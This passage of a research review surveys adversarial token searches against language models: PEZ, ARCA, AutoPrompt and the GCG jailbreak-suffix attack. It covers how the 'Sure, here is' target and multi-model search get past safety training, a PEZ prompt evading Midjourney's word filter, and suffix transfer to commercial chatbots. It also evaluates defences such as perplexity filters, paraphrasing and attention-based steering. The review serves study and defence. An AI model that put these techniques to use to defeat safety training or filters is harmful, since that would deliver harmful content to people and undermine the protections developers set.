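The earlier example shows how PEZ differs from the 2019 projection method. The current token is at (0, 0), the gradient is (−2, −1) and the step size is 0.1. The first step reaches (0.2, 0.1), where the nearest token is still the current one. The older method returns to (0, 0) and can repeat this step forever. PEZ continues from (0.2, 0.1), so its second step reaches (0.4, 0.2), where the nearest token is candidate C at (0.5, 0.5), and the prompt changes. PEZ therefore needs no shortlist or exact checks.

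On SST-2 with GPT-2 Large, PEZ's prompts scored 88.1%, compared with 80.8% for the bare template and 93.4% for a soft prompt. A version of AutoPrompt scored 87.6%, but Wen and colleagues had replaced its shortlist and exact checks with plain projection to save time, so the comparison doesn't show that PEZ beats Shin and colleagues' original search. GCG was later compared with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ on aligned chat models.

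PEZ can also find prompts for image generators. The loss can come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and the search then returns a short prompt that makes the generator produce pictures similar to a given one. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to get around a word filter in the image service Midjourney, which had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph. A prompt found by the search still reproduced the photograph without using that word.

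### Auditing a model

Developers can use the same kind of search to look for bad behaviour before they release a model. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together. The auditor writes a score $\phi(x, o)$ that is high for the behaviour in question, such as a harmless prompt followed by a toxic output. The model must also really produce $o$ when it picks its most probable token at every step. That requirement has no gradient, so the search maximizes

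$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

instead, where $\lambda$ sets how much the output's probability counts. If $p(o \mid x)$ is above one half, every token of $o$ must have a probability above one half at its own step, so the model is certain to choose it.

The usual first-order estimate fails for output tokens. Changing an output token affects the probability of later tokens, which the gradient captures because the token is part of the input for those steps. The change also affects the probability of the token itself given the text before it, which the gradient misses. For the last output token, the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ is therefore zero. Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, computes the missing part exactly from a single run of the model, which gives the probability of every possible token at that position. It estimates the rest from gradients averaged over several random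 tokens, then checks a shortlist exactly.

"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" (Jones et al., 2023) compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA. One test searched for prompts that made GPT-2 produce specific three-token toxic comments. Among the comments that at least one run of some method elicited, ARCA succeeded on 58% on average, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. Another test searched jointly for a prompt without toxic words and a toxic output. ARCA regularly found such pairs, while AutoPrompt never did, because it lacks ARCA's exact term for output tokens.

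ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. It also found outdated facts, such as Rick Scott being governor of Florida. An auditor has to choose the score carefully, because when Jones and colleagues included a neural toxicity classifier in it, the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. They scored single words instead. They also acknowledge that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In the test with fixed outputs, the average ARCA run missed about 40% of the toxic comments that GPT-2 was known to produce for some prompt.

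## The greedy coordinate gradient attack on aligned models (2023 to 2026)

By mid-2023 developers were routinely training chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two existing searches, ARCA and GBDA, on such models and found that the searches mostly failed.

A chat application adds a marker after the user's message to show where the reply begins, so the attacker never controls the last tokens that the model reads before answering. Carlini and colleagues let each search change up to 30 tokens of the user's message in an ordinary conversation. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on Meta's LLaMA, which had no safety training. On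 Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA succeeded 1% of the time.

The searches could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because the searches were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. They put up to a million token sequences in front of short pieces of Wikipedia text, ran GPT-2 on each, and picked out rare outputs that at least one sequence had produced. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of these cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they found solutions in 30.6% and 9.5%. Since both searches failed in most cases where a solution was known to exist, their failure on Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust.

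The same team also attacked chat models that accept images, and could make them produce the chosen toxic text every time because pixels can be changed in tiny steps. They conjectured that a better text search would break aligned text models too. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), with Carlini and Nasr among its co-authors, introduced the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search, which confirmed the conjecture.

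### An agreeing first sentence

GCG adds a 20-token suffix after the user's request and leaves the request unchanged. The search minimizes the sum of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a target text. Zou and colleagues chose as the target the opening of a reply that agrees and restates the request, starting with "Sure, here is". The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually go on, as Carlini and colleagues had seen with toxic replies. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because it would fit only one request, and many other answers to that request would serve equally well.

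Restating the request in the target matters because a search for "Sure" alone could produce a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. That suffix would make "Sure" likely, but the reply would be harmless.

A single token can account for most of this loss. Suppose a model gives the first word of the opening a probability of 0.001 and then, given that word, assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the next nine tokens. The first word contributes 6.9 to the loss, and the other nine tokens together contribute 0.95. The 2019 loss for GPT-2, which favours tokens that are already likely, would have given little weight to that first word.

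### Comparing swaps at every position

As in the earlier searches, each step computes one gradient and uses it to shortlist tokens for every position in the suffix. GCG then samples swaps at random from all the shortlists together, runs the model on each to measure its true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The search is greedy because it always keeps the best swap it has checked, and it changes one coordinate, or token position, at a time. Like AutoPrompt, it leaves the current token's term out of the shortlist score. This does no harm because the search uses the exact loss to compare swaps at different positions.

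AutoPrompt differs from the greedy coordinate gradient attack only in that it picks a position first and checks swaps at that position alone. Suppose a suffix has three positions, and the best available swaps there would lower the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A search that picks its position at random would lower the loss by 0.4 on average, while one that compares all three can lower it by 0.9.

With 20 positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, there are 5,120 possible swaps. Zou and colleagues checked 512 per step, about 26 for each position, so GCG can easily miss the best swap at any one of them. Even so, they found that comparing positions worked far better than checking one position thoroughly, and called the size of the effect surprising.

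Their comparison may slightly overstate GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt. They gave both methods the same settings, but AutoPrompt considers only one position at each step, and a shortlist of 256 tokens allows only 256 different swaps there. If AutoPrompt drew its 512 swaps the way GCG does, at least half of its model runs were repeats.

### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the search adds up the losses for all of them, much as the 2019 search averaged over film reviews. Each request has its own target, a sentence agreeing to that request, whereas a trigger for a classifier pushes every review toward the same label.

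Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. They limited the length of each request's gradient before summing the gradients, so that no single request could dominate the shortlist of candidate tokens. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. The gradients can also be summed across several models, and suffixes found this way also worked on some commercial chat models.

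### Results on two open models

The test set, AdvBench, has two parts. The first contains 500 harmful texts, averaging 16 tokens, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the text exactly. The second contains 500 harmful requests, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The table gives success rates on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's aligned chat model. Each rate is measured on 100 texts or requests, and the shared suffix was tested on requests that the search had not used.

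| Search | Vicuna, exact text | Vicuna, one suffix per request | Vicuna, shared suffix | Llama 2, exact text | Llama 2, one suffix per request | Llama 2, shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt does as well as GCG on the requests put to Vicuna, so a search method from 2020 was enough to break Vicuna once the search used the right loss. Carlini and colleagues had skipped AutoPrompt's family of methods on the grounds that ARCA was stronger, but they were also trying to elicit a toxic phrase in the middle of an innocent conversation, which is harder.

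The change to the search helps most on the exact texts and on Llama 2. A model can comply without producing the agreeing opening word for word, but it produces an exact text only if every token is its first choice, which requires a very low loss. On Vicuna, GCG reduced the average loss to 0.1, while AutoPrompt stopped at 0.5.

Oddly, a single suffix built for 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests on Llama 2, while a separate search for each request succeeded only 56% of the time. Zou and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the shared search tests each swap on many requests, so it uses much more computation and its comparisons are less noisy. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because the 84% comes from one suffix from one run, and suffixes vary a great deal.

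The method is a small change to known ones. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had done this earlier because researchers were still thinking about classifiers, where an attack has to leave the correct label unchanged and a string of nonsense proves little. Attacks on aligned models don't have this problem, because no added text makes it right for the model to give a harmful answer.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

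Checking whether an attack produced an exact text is simple, but replies to requests have to be judged. Many studies of GCG do this crudely, by searching the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting a success if they find none. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks once with this method and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

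| Model | No refusal phrase found | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% |

Between a third and two fifths of the apparent successes fail under the stricter judge. A reply can lack a refusal phrase and still be useless. Some GCG suffixes make a model agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second, so an agreeing opening doesn't prove success. Searches for bad words can also misclassify replies. Carlini and colleagues' check counted a reply as toxic when Vicuna cursed at the user and then explained that it was kidding.

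The keyword test can also fail completely. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, writes out its reasoning before answering, and that text rarely contains the standard refusal phrases, so Tan and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4o alone.

They conclude that larger models are more robust, but they tested three models from three developers, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Their search was also small. It checked 20,000 swaps (100 in each of 200 steps), compared with 256,000 in the original GCG. The 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B therefore comes from a weak version of the attack, and a longer search could well do better.

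*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, also with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests for Mistral-7B, 91% for Vicuna-7B, 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, 40% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 11% for DeepSeek's 7B chat model. The large gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 therefore remains under a stricter judge, but the figure for Llama 2 is well below the original 56%.

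### What a suffix does inside the model

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes, each for a single request, on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google chat model. They tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests, nearly 900,000 combinations, and graded the replies with a trained classifier. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some suffixes are therefore close to universal even though each was made for only one request.

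To learn how the adversarial suffixes work, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 1,000 successful attacks, they cut the attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. The attacks consistently failed when they cut the path to the few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. Cutting other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the start of the reply, only sometimes stopped an attack.

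A suffix does more than produce the agreeing opening, such as "Sure", that the search aimed for. The researchers tested this by writing that opening into the reply themselves and cutting the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the cut does not work merely by preventing the opening.

They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They copied what attention had delivered to the marker tokens in the successful run into the failed run, and most of the failed attacks then worked.

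Next they measured how much of that delivery comes from the suffix. Let $y$ be the vector that attention adds to the last marker token in one layer, and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\|y\|^2},$$

and the shares of all the earlier tokens add up to 1. If $y$ is (3, 4), of which the suffix supplies (3, 3) and the request (0, 1), the suffix's share is 21/25, or 0.84, and the request's is 0.16.

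GCG suffixes had a share more than 1.5 times that of other text in the same place, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten attacks. The harmful request lost almost all its influence. Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. This correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62), so the share explains a good part of the difference between suffixes but far from all of it. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused.

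Other evidence points to the same place in the text. Researchers estimate a "refusal direction" in a chat model's internal state by comparing harmful and harmless requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most successful suffixes push the state well away from that direction, while the least successful hardly move it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used a later variant of GCG and found that the suffixes had already shifted the model's state at the last marker token before the reply toward concepts such as generating harmful content.

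The attention account doesn't explain every case. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimized the tokens at the start of the message, the attacks still succeeded, on some models more often than with a suffix. Yet in most layers the model's attention stayed mainly on the request. Position evidently affects how these sequences work, so the attention account may apply only to suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. While the model runs, the defence finds the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the marker tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their strength. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by at most one point, and scores for following ordinary instructions fell by about two. The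 suffixes came from searches on the undefended models, so an attacker who searched with the defence on might do better.

### Perplexity filters

Later in 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested several standard defences against GCG suffixes in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The first was a perplexity filter, which rejects any message with a higher perplexity than any of AdvBench's plain requests. A second version applies the test to every stretch of ten tokens, so that a long ordinary message can't hide a short run of gibberish.

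The plain filter caught essentially every attack on five models, and the version that checks each stretch of text separately caught them all. But the plain filter rejected 6% of ordinary instructions on average and the second rejected 9%, rising to 11% and 15% when perplexity was measured with Vicuna. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the second filter would reject about 90 ordinary messages for each attack it stopped. Jain and colleagues call this untenable for a filter used alone, and suggest passing suspicious messages to another defence instead of dropping them.

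They then let the attacker adapt by adding a perplexity term to the loss. Combined attacks like this usually succeed easily on images, but here the search could not keep perplexity low and still break the model. As the weight on perplexity grew, the attack soon did no better than the request alone. At best, about a third of the adapted attacks got past the filter that checks text one stretch at a time. The paper acknowledges that this result reflects the limits of 2023 search methods as much as the strength of the filter.

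Attackers have since mostly evaded the perplexity filter with attacks written in ordinary language. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) measured perplexities of about 6 to 320 for plain AdvBench requests, mostly above 6,000 for GCG attacks, and 12 to 270 for attacks from AutoDAN, a method that produces readable text. No perplexity threshold can separate the plain requests from the AutoDAN attacks. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from four attack methods and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. That left 213 GCG prompts and 1,038 AutoDAN prompts, and 40.4% of the remaining AutoDAN prompts still worked.

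*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper on instructions that attackers hide in documents or emails, also found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produces gibberish but badly against attacks that people can read.

Whether a token search can itself produce low-perplexity text seems to depend on the target. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) attacked routers, programs that decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should answer a question, and found that also searching for low perplexity hardly reduced the attack's success. A router makes a single choice, which may be much easier to steer than a chat model's whole reply.

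### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

A suffix depends on its exact tokens, so rewriting the message should destroy it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each message before the target model saw it:

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | Request with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, so models answered harmful requests about as often as they would without a suffix, which for Alpaca is very often. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to harmless instructions by 10% to 15%.

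An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to paraphrase and ran GCG on it to find a message that would make it return a ten-token attack string unchanged, and it did. They showed this for one string and with full access to the paraphraser's weights, so the defence is harder to beat when the company keeps its paraphraser private.

A milder defense keeps the text unchanged but randomly splits some of its tokens into smaller pieces. This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it also raised the success rate of harmful requests without an adversarial suffix from 6% to 11%. Safety training evidently depends partly on the usual tokenization.

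### Adversarial training

Finding one GCG suffix takes hours, and Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model runs for a search on two models. This made it impractical to generate new attacks for every training batch, as in HotFlip. Jain and colleagues instead mixed in harmful prompts written by people in a fifth of the training steps, with a refusal as the correct answer.

Training on the mixture barely helped. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against the ordinary model, 96% against one trained on the mixture from the start, and 95% against one trained on it afterwards. A harsher version, which also trained the model away from harmful answers, made it repeat the same words in response to almost every prompt.

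These figures are weak evidence about adversarial training in general. The model was never trained on GCG suffixes, and it answered 95% of harmful requests even without one, so the attack had few refusals to overturn.

### Defences in 2026

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, compared newer defences on five open models. Their success rates without any defence put three generations of token search side by side:

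| Model | Request alone | 2019 trigger search | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 26.2% | 45.4% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.9% | 16.2% | 25.9% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 12.0% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.2% | 69.1% |

GCG is clearly ahead only on Vicuna. On Llama 2, where Zou and colleagues had found its widest lead over AutoPrompt on requests, there is no gap, and GCG's rate is 12.0%, far below the 56% they reported. The requests came from three benchmarks instead of one and the judging was different, so the rates don't directly contradict each other. But the results suggest that GCG's lead over AutoPrompt depends heavily on the set-up.

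Several recent defences add fixed text or vectors to every request to remind the model to refuse harmful ones. One of them, RPO, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 0.4%. But it also cut the share of harmless requests that Vicuna answered from 90.9% to 11.8% when those requests sounded alarming, such as a student asking for help after having "bombed" a test. On OpenChat, which seldom refuses anything, GCG still succeeded 69.6% of the time, because a fixed reminder can do little for a model with weak safety training.

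Obidov and colleagues propose a defence that adapts to each request. A small added network reads the model's internal state partway through and computes a vector that steers the remaining layers toward refusing or answering. The defence kept GCG's success rate below 1% on all five models, which still answered at least 93% of the harmless requests. The network learned from 50 examples of GCG and handwritten attacks, and the test used the same kinds of attack or closely related ones.

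The tests used 230 prompts per attack against each defence, which is a weaker test than letting an attacker search against the defended model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised token searches that outperformed more than 30 published ones, including GCG, and also broke a model trained to resist such attacks.

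## Do triggers carry over to other models? (2019 to 2026)

"Universal" has two meanings in this literature. Wallace and colleagues use it for a sequence that works on any input from a dataset when given to the same model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy ask whether one sequence works on many models. A sequence that works across inputs can still fail on other models. This matters to attackers with only black-box access, because they depend on transfer between models.

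### Classifiers, question answering and GPT-2

The first evidence suggested that triggers could carry over to other models. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and tested them on a third, a Decomposable Attention model with ELMo embeddings. On entailment examples, the five most damaging words lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of 90.3 points, compared with 88.7 and 89.0 points for the two search models. On neutral examples, its accuracy fell by 64.1 points, about the same as for the plain Decomposable Attention model (63.7) but less than for ESIM (80.9).

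This was an easy test of transfer because the third model had the same design as one of the source models and the same training data as both. Most of the words are giveaway words in SNLI, so any model trained on SNLI is likely to have learned them.

The SQuAD triggers are a harder test because no list of words accounts for them. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on BiDAF and tested them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, a BiDAF with ELMo's embeddings, and a BiDAF that also takes characters as input. They then repeated the search on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting weights. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the planted answer.

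| Question | Search ran on | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | one or two copies (same trigger) | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | one copy | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | two copies | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| When | one copy | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | two copies | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| Where | one copy | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
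| Where | two copies | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that searching on two copies improves transfer except on "why" questions. The average over the three unseen models did rise from 13.8% to 23.2% for "who" and from 8.2% to 17.8% for "where", but it fell from 23.4% to 22.8% for "when". Every trigger that changed when the second copy was added was also weaker on BiDAF itself, which suggests that part of the original triggers' success depended on one particular set of weights.

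Some of the remaining transfer may come from the planted answer rather than the words around it. The planted date alone succeeded on 28.6% of "when" questions on BiDAF, more than the full trigger achieved on QANet.

Removing tokens gave another sign that the triggers had overfit to the source model. As with the "why" trigger, the best shortened versions worked better on the ELMo model, raising success from 31.4% to 42.8% for "when" questions and from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where". Wallace and colleagues picked these versions by querying the ELMo model, so the results don't show pure transfer.

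The GPT-2 trigger also worked on the next larger GPT-2 model, which has 345 million weights. The larger model's texts were more fluent, and 58% were explicitly racist, compared with 63% from the smaller model. Both models learned from the same web pages. According to Zou and colleagues, auditing work by Jones and colleagues found that about half of a set of prompts that made GPT-2 produce three-token toxic phrases also worked on davinci-002, a later and larger OpenAI model.

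### From a pretrained model to the classifiers built on it

Many classifiers are public pretrained models that a company has trained further on its own task. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* tested whether an attacker who has only the public model can break the classifiers built from it, without knowing what they classify.

The researchers took Wikipedia text, hid one word in each passage, and searched for short triggers that made RoBERTa-large least likely to fill in the correct word. This search needed no labelled examples from any task. They then built prompt-based classifiers from the same model for six tasks, including fake-news and hate-speech detection. These classifiers state the task as a sentence with a blank, as AutoPrompt does, but training also adjusts the model's weights. Most of them were trained on only 16 examples per label.

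The best set of five-token triggers flipped an average of 49.9% of correct predictions, compared with about 18% for random words. Each attack could try three triggers and counted as a success if any worked. Results varied widely with the wording of the classifier's template, and more training examples weakened the attack.

The same triggers also flipped an average of about 41% of predictions on classifiers built from BERT-large. The paper gives no figure for random words on BERT, so it is unknown how much of that 41% is due to the search. Longer triggers were weaker on BERT than on RoBERTa, but three-token triggers flipped about 39% of predictions on BERT and 36% on RoBERTa. This means the extra strength of the longer triggers was partly specific to RoBERTa.

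Triggers had little effect on conventional classifiers, which drop the blank and add a new output layer. Triggers designed for these classifiers flipped about 9% of predictions, compared with 7% for random words. The researchers found that ordinary training greatly changes the internal vector these classifiers use to make predictions. Prompt-based classifiers still use the model's original word predictions, so they keep more of its weaknesses.

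### Commercial chat models

In 2023 Zou and colleagues tested suffixes found using open models on chat models whose weights were not public. They ran the GCG search on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once, then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests.

| What the message contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
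| Request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, from two Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix, from two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

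People usually quote the figures in the last row, which count a request as broken if any one of four suffixes works on it, including the joined suffix. They therefore don't measure how well a single universal sequence works. No short suffix worked on more than half of the requests to any of these models. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies per message and counted a success if any of them complied.

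The paper reports inconsistent attack success rates. The introduction gives up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, respectively.

Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long message and returned a request for clarification. Using more source models didn't always help either. Adding the Guanaco models raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. This comparison slightly favors the Vicuna row, because it shows the better of two suffixes.

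Zou and colleagues say they chose Vicuna and Guanaco largely for simplicity. Because the two models share a tokenizer, their one-hot gradients have one column for each token of the same vocabulary, so the search can add the tables together. The choice may also have affected the results, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

Running the search for too long can also make a suffix transfer less well. During the run on four models, the loss fell steeply in the first half and then levelled off. Success on the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second, while the suffix was still improving on the models used in the search. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, which Wallace and colleagues had also encountered with BiDAF.

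### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the search with the same three combinations of source models, made three triggers for each combination, and tested them on 13 open chat models. They report the change in success rate, which is the share of harmful replies with the trigger minus the share without it, in percentage points.

Transfer was inconsistent. Triggers from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The triggers had almost no effect on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, and the average change was zero for one model from each family.

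Developers used preference optimization for all three families, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the others had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone, in which the model imitates example answers. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, since it had no preference optimization and still resisted many of the triggers.

Running the search directly on the preference-optimized models didn't solve the attacker's problem. Triggers made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three triggers had no effect, so the third must account for the whole increase, about 3 of the 25 requests. Triggers made on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although the same company built both.

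A model can learn to refuse harmful requests as another model does without becoming as robust to triggers. Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Averaged over five benchmarks, the imitator gave harmful replies to 0.2% of plain requests, compared with 0% for the original. But a search on the imitator found effective triggers within its first few steps, while the original resisted the search.

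Although triggers rarely transferred between models in these experiments, those that broke fine-tuned models often worked on new requests. On four of these models, the effect was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search, and it carried over to other benchmarks, including one on hate speech.

### Why the two studies disagree

The designs differ in several ways, and most of the differences lower the later figures.

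| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the transfer test | 388 outside the search | the 25 from the search |
| Judge | mainly a search for refusal phrases | Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text |
| Score | best suffix, or any of several | average of three triggers |
| Requests the model answers anyway | counted | subtracted |
| Targets | open and commercial models | 13 open models, six of them preference-optimized |

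The scoring method alone can change the reported success rate a lot. If three triggers succeed on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, the best scores 60% and the average is 20%. The best score matters to an attacker who can test several triggers before using one, while the average shows what to expect from a single run of the search.

Meade and colleagues checked that their version of the search was not simply worse than the original. Using the refusal-phrase test and the original kind of requests, they came close to the 2023 figures on the four open models they rechecked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have changed in the meantime. The 2023 measurements therefore hold up fairly well, and the dispute is about how far they generalize.

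Meade and colleagues' later study used only 25 requests, so each one is worth 4 percentage points and small differences mean little. They also stopped every search after 24 hours, and many searches on preference-optimized models had found nothing by then. Their results show that GCG rarely finds a transferable trigger for such models, but they don't rule out that such triggers exist.

### Plain sentences and reasoning models

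Rajeev and colleagues tested additions in 2025 that are readable sentences, but they also relied on transfer to find them. Searching on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 would have been slow and expensive because it writes out long reasoning before each answer, so they used the cheaper DeepSeek V3, from the same developer, as a stand-in. For up to 20 rounds, GPT-4o proposed changes to a problem, V3 tried to solve the changed problem, and another model checked the answer.

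V3 solved 1,618 of 2,000 unaltered problems, and the search made it fail on 574 of those. When Rajeev and colleagues gave the 574 altered problems to R1, it got 114 wrong, a transfer rate of 20%. By their hand check, about 60% of the 114 still asked the original question, and R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of these. That leaves roughly 55 problems, or 10% of the 574.

They also tested the three general-purpose sentences on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that had been trained on R1's outputs. Its error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to a mistake. As with R1, three tries without any attack would produce about as many errors by chance (8.2%). The savings advice multiplied the Qwen model's errors by 1.94, and the other two sentences each multiplied them by 1.24. The ranking of the sentences didn't carry over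 from R1, whose errors increased most with the suggestive question.

The effect on length was clearer. With an added sentence, 28.0% of R1's answers and 42.2% of the Qwen model's grew to more than 1.5 times their original length. The same happened to 26.4% of answers from OpenAI's o1 and 16.8% from o3-mini, neither of which was used in the search. Some of this growth would happen without any attack, because the length of a reasoning model's answers varies from run to run.

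Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that the odds of a wrong answer rose by up to 700% for models including Qwen 3 and Phi-4. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting error rates. For example, it would fit a rise from 1% to about 7.5%.

### Shared data, imitation and artifacts

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a sequence works on a model that the search never used.

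The simplest explanation for transfer is shared training data. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among language models trained on similar sources, and the GPT-2 and SNLI results fit this. But those models also shared much of their design. No transfer study so far has run a proper test, which would train models of one design on separate collections of text, and models of different designs on the same text, then compare transfer within each group.

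Another explanation is that suffixes transfer better when the source model has learned to imitate the target. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and that Claude 2 looked robust partly because no source model had learned from Claude. They proposed training models to imitate Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer improved. In their initial test, suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of commercial models, but that average doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude.

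Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a fuller version of the test on open models. They trained three smaller models to imitate larger or unrelated models, using those models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions plus the smaller models' own refusals. The training data included none of the imitated models' responses to harmful requests. In all three cases, attacks that were strong on the smaller model worked better on the imitated model after the training than before it, and so did new GCG suffixes made on the smaller model.

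This is good evidence that imitation can raise transfer, although a control in which the source model imitates a third model would make it stronger. Imitation is evidently not enough when the target is robust. Meade and colleagues tried source models against Llama-2-7B-Chat that included their imitator of it, and nothing they tried had more than a negligible effect.

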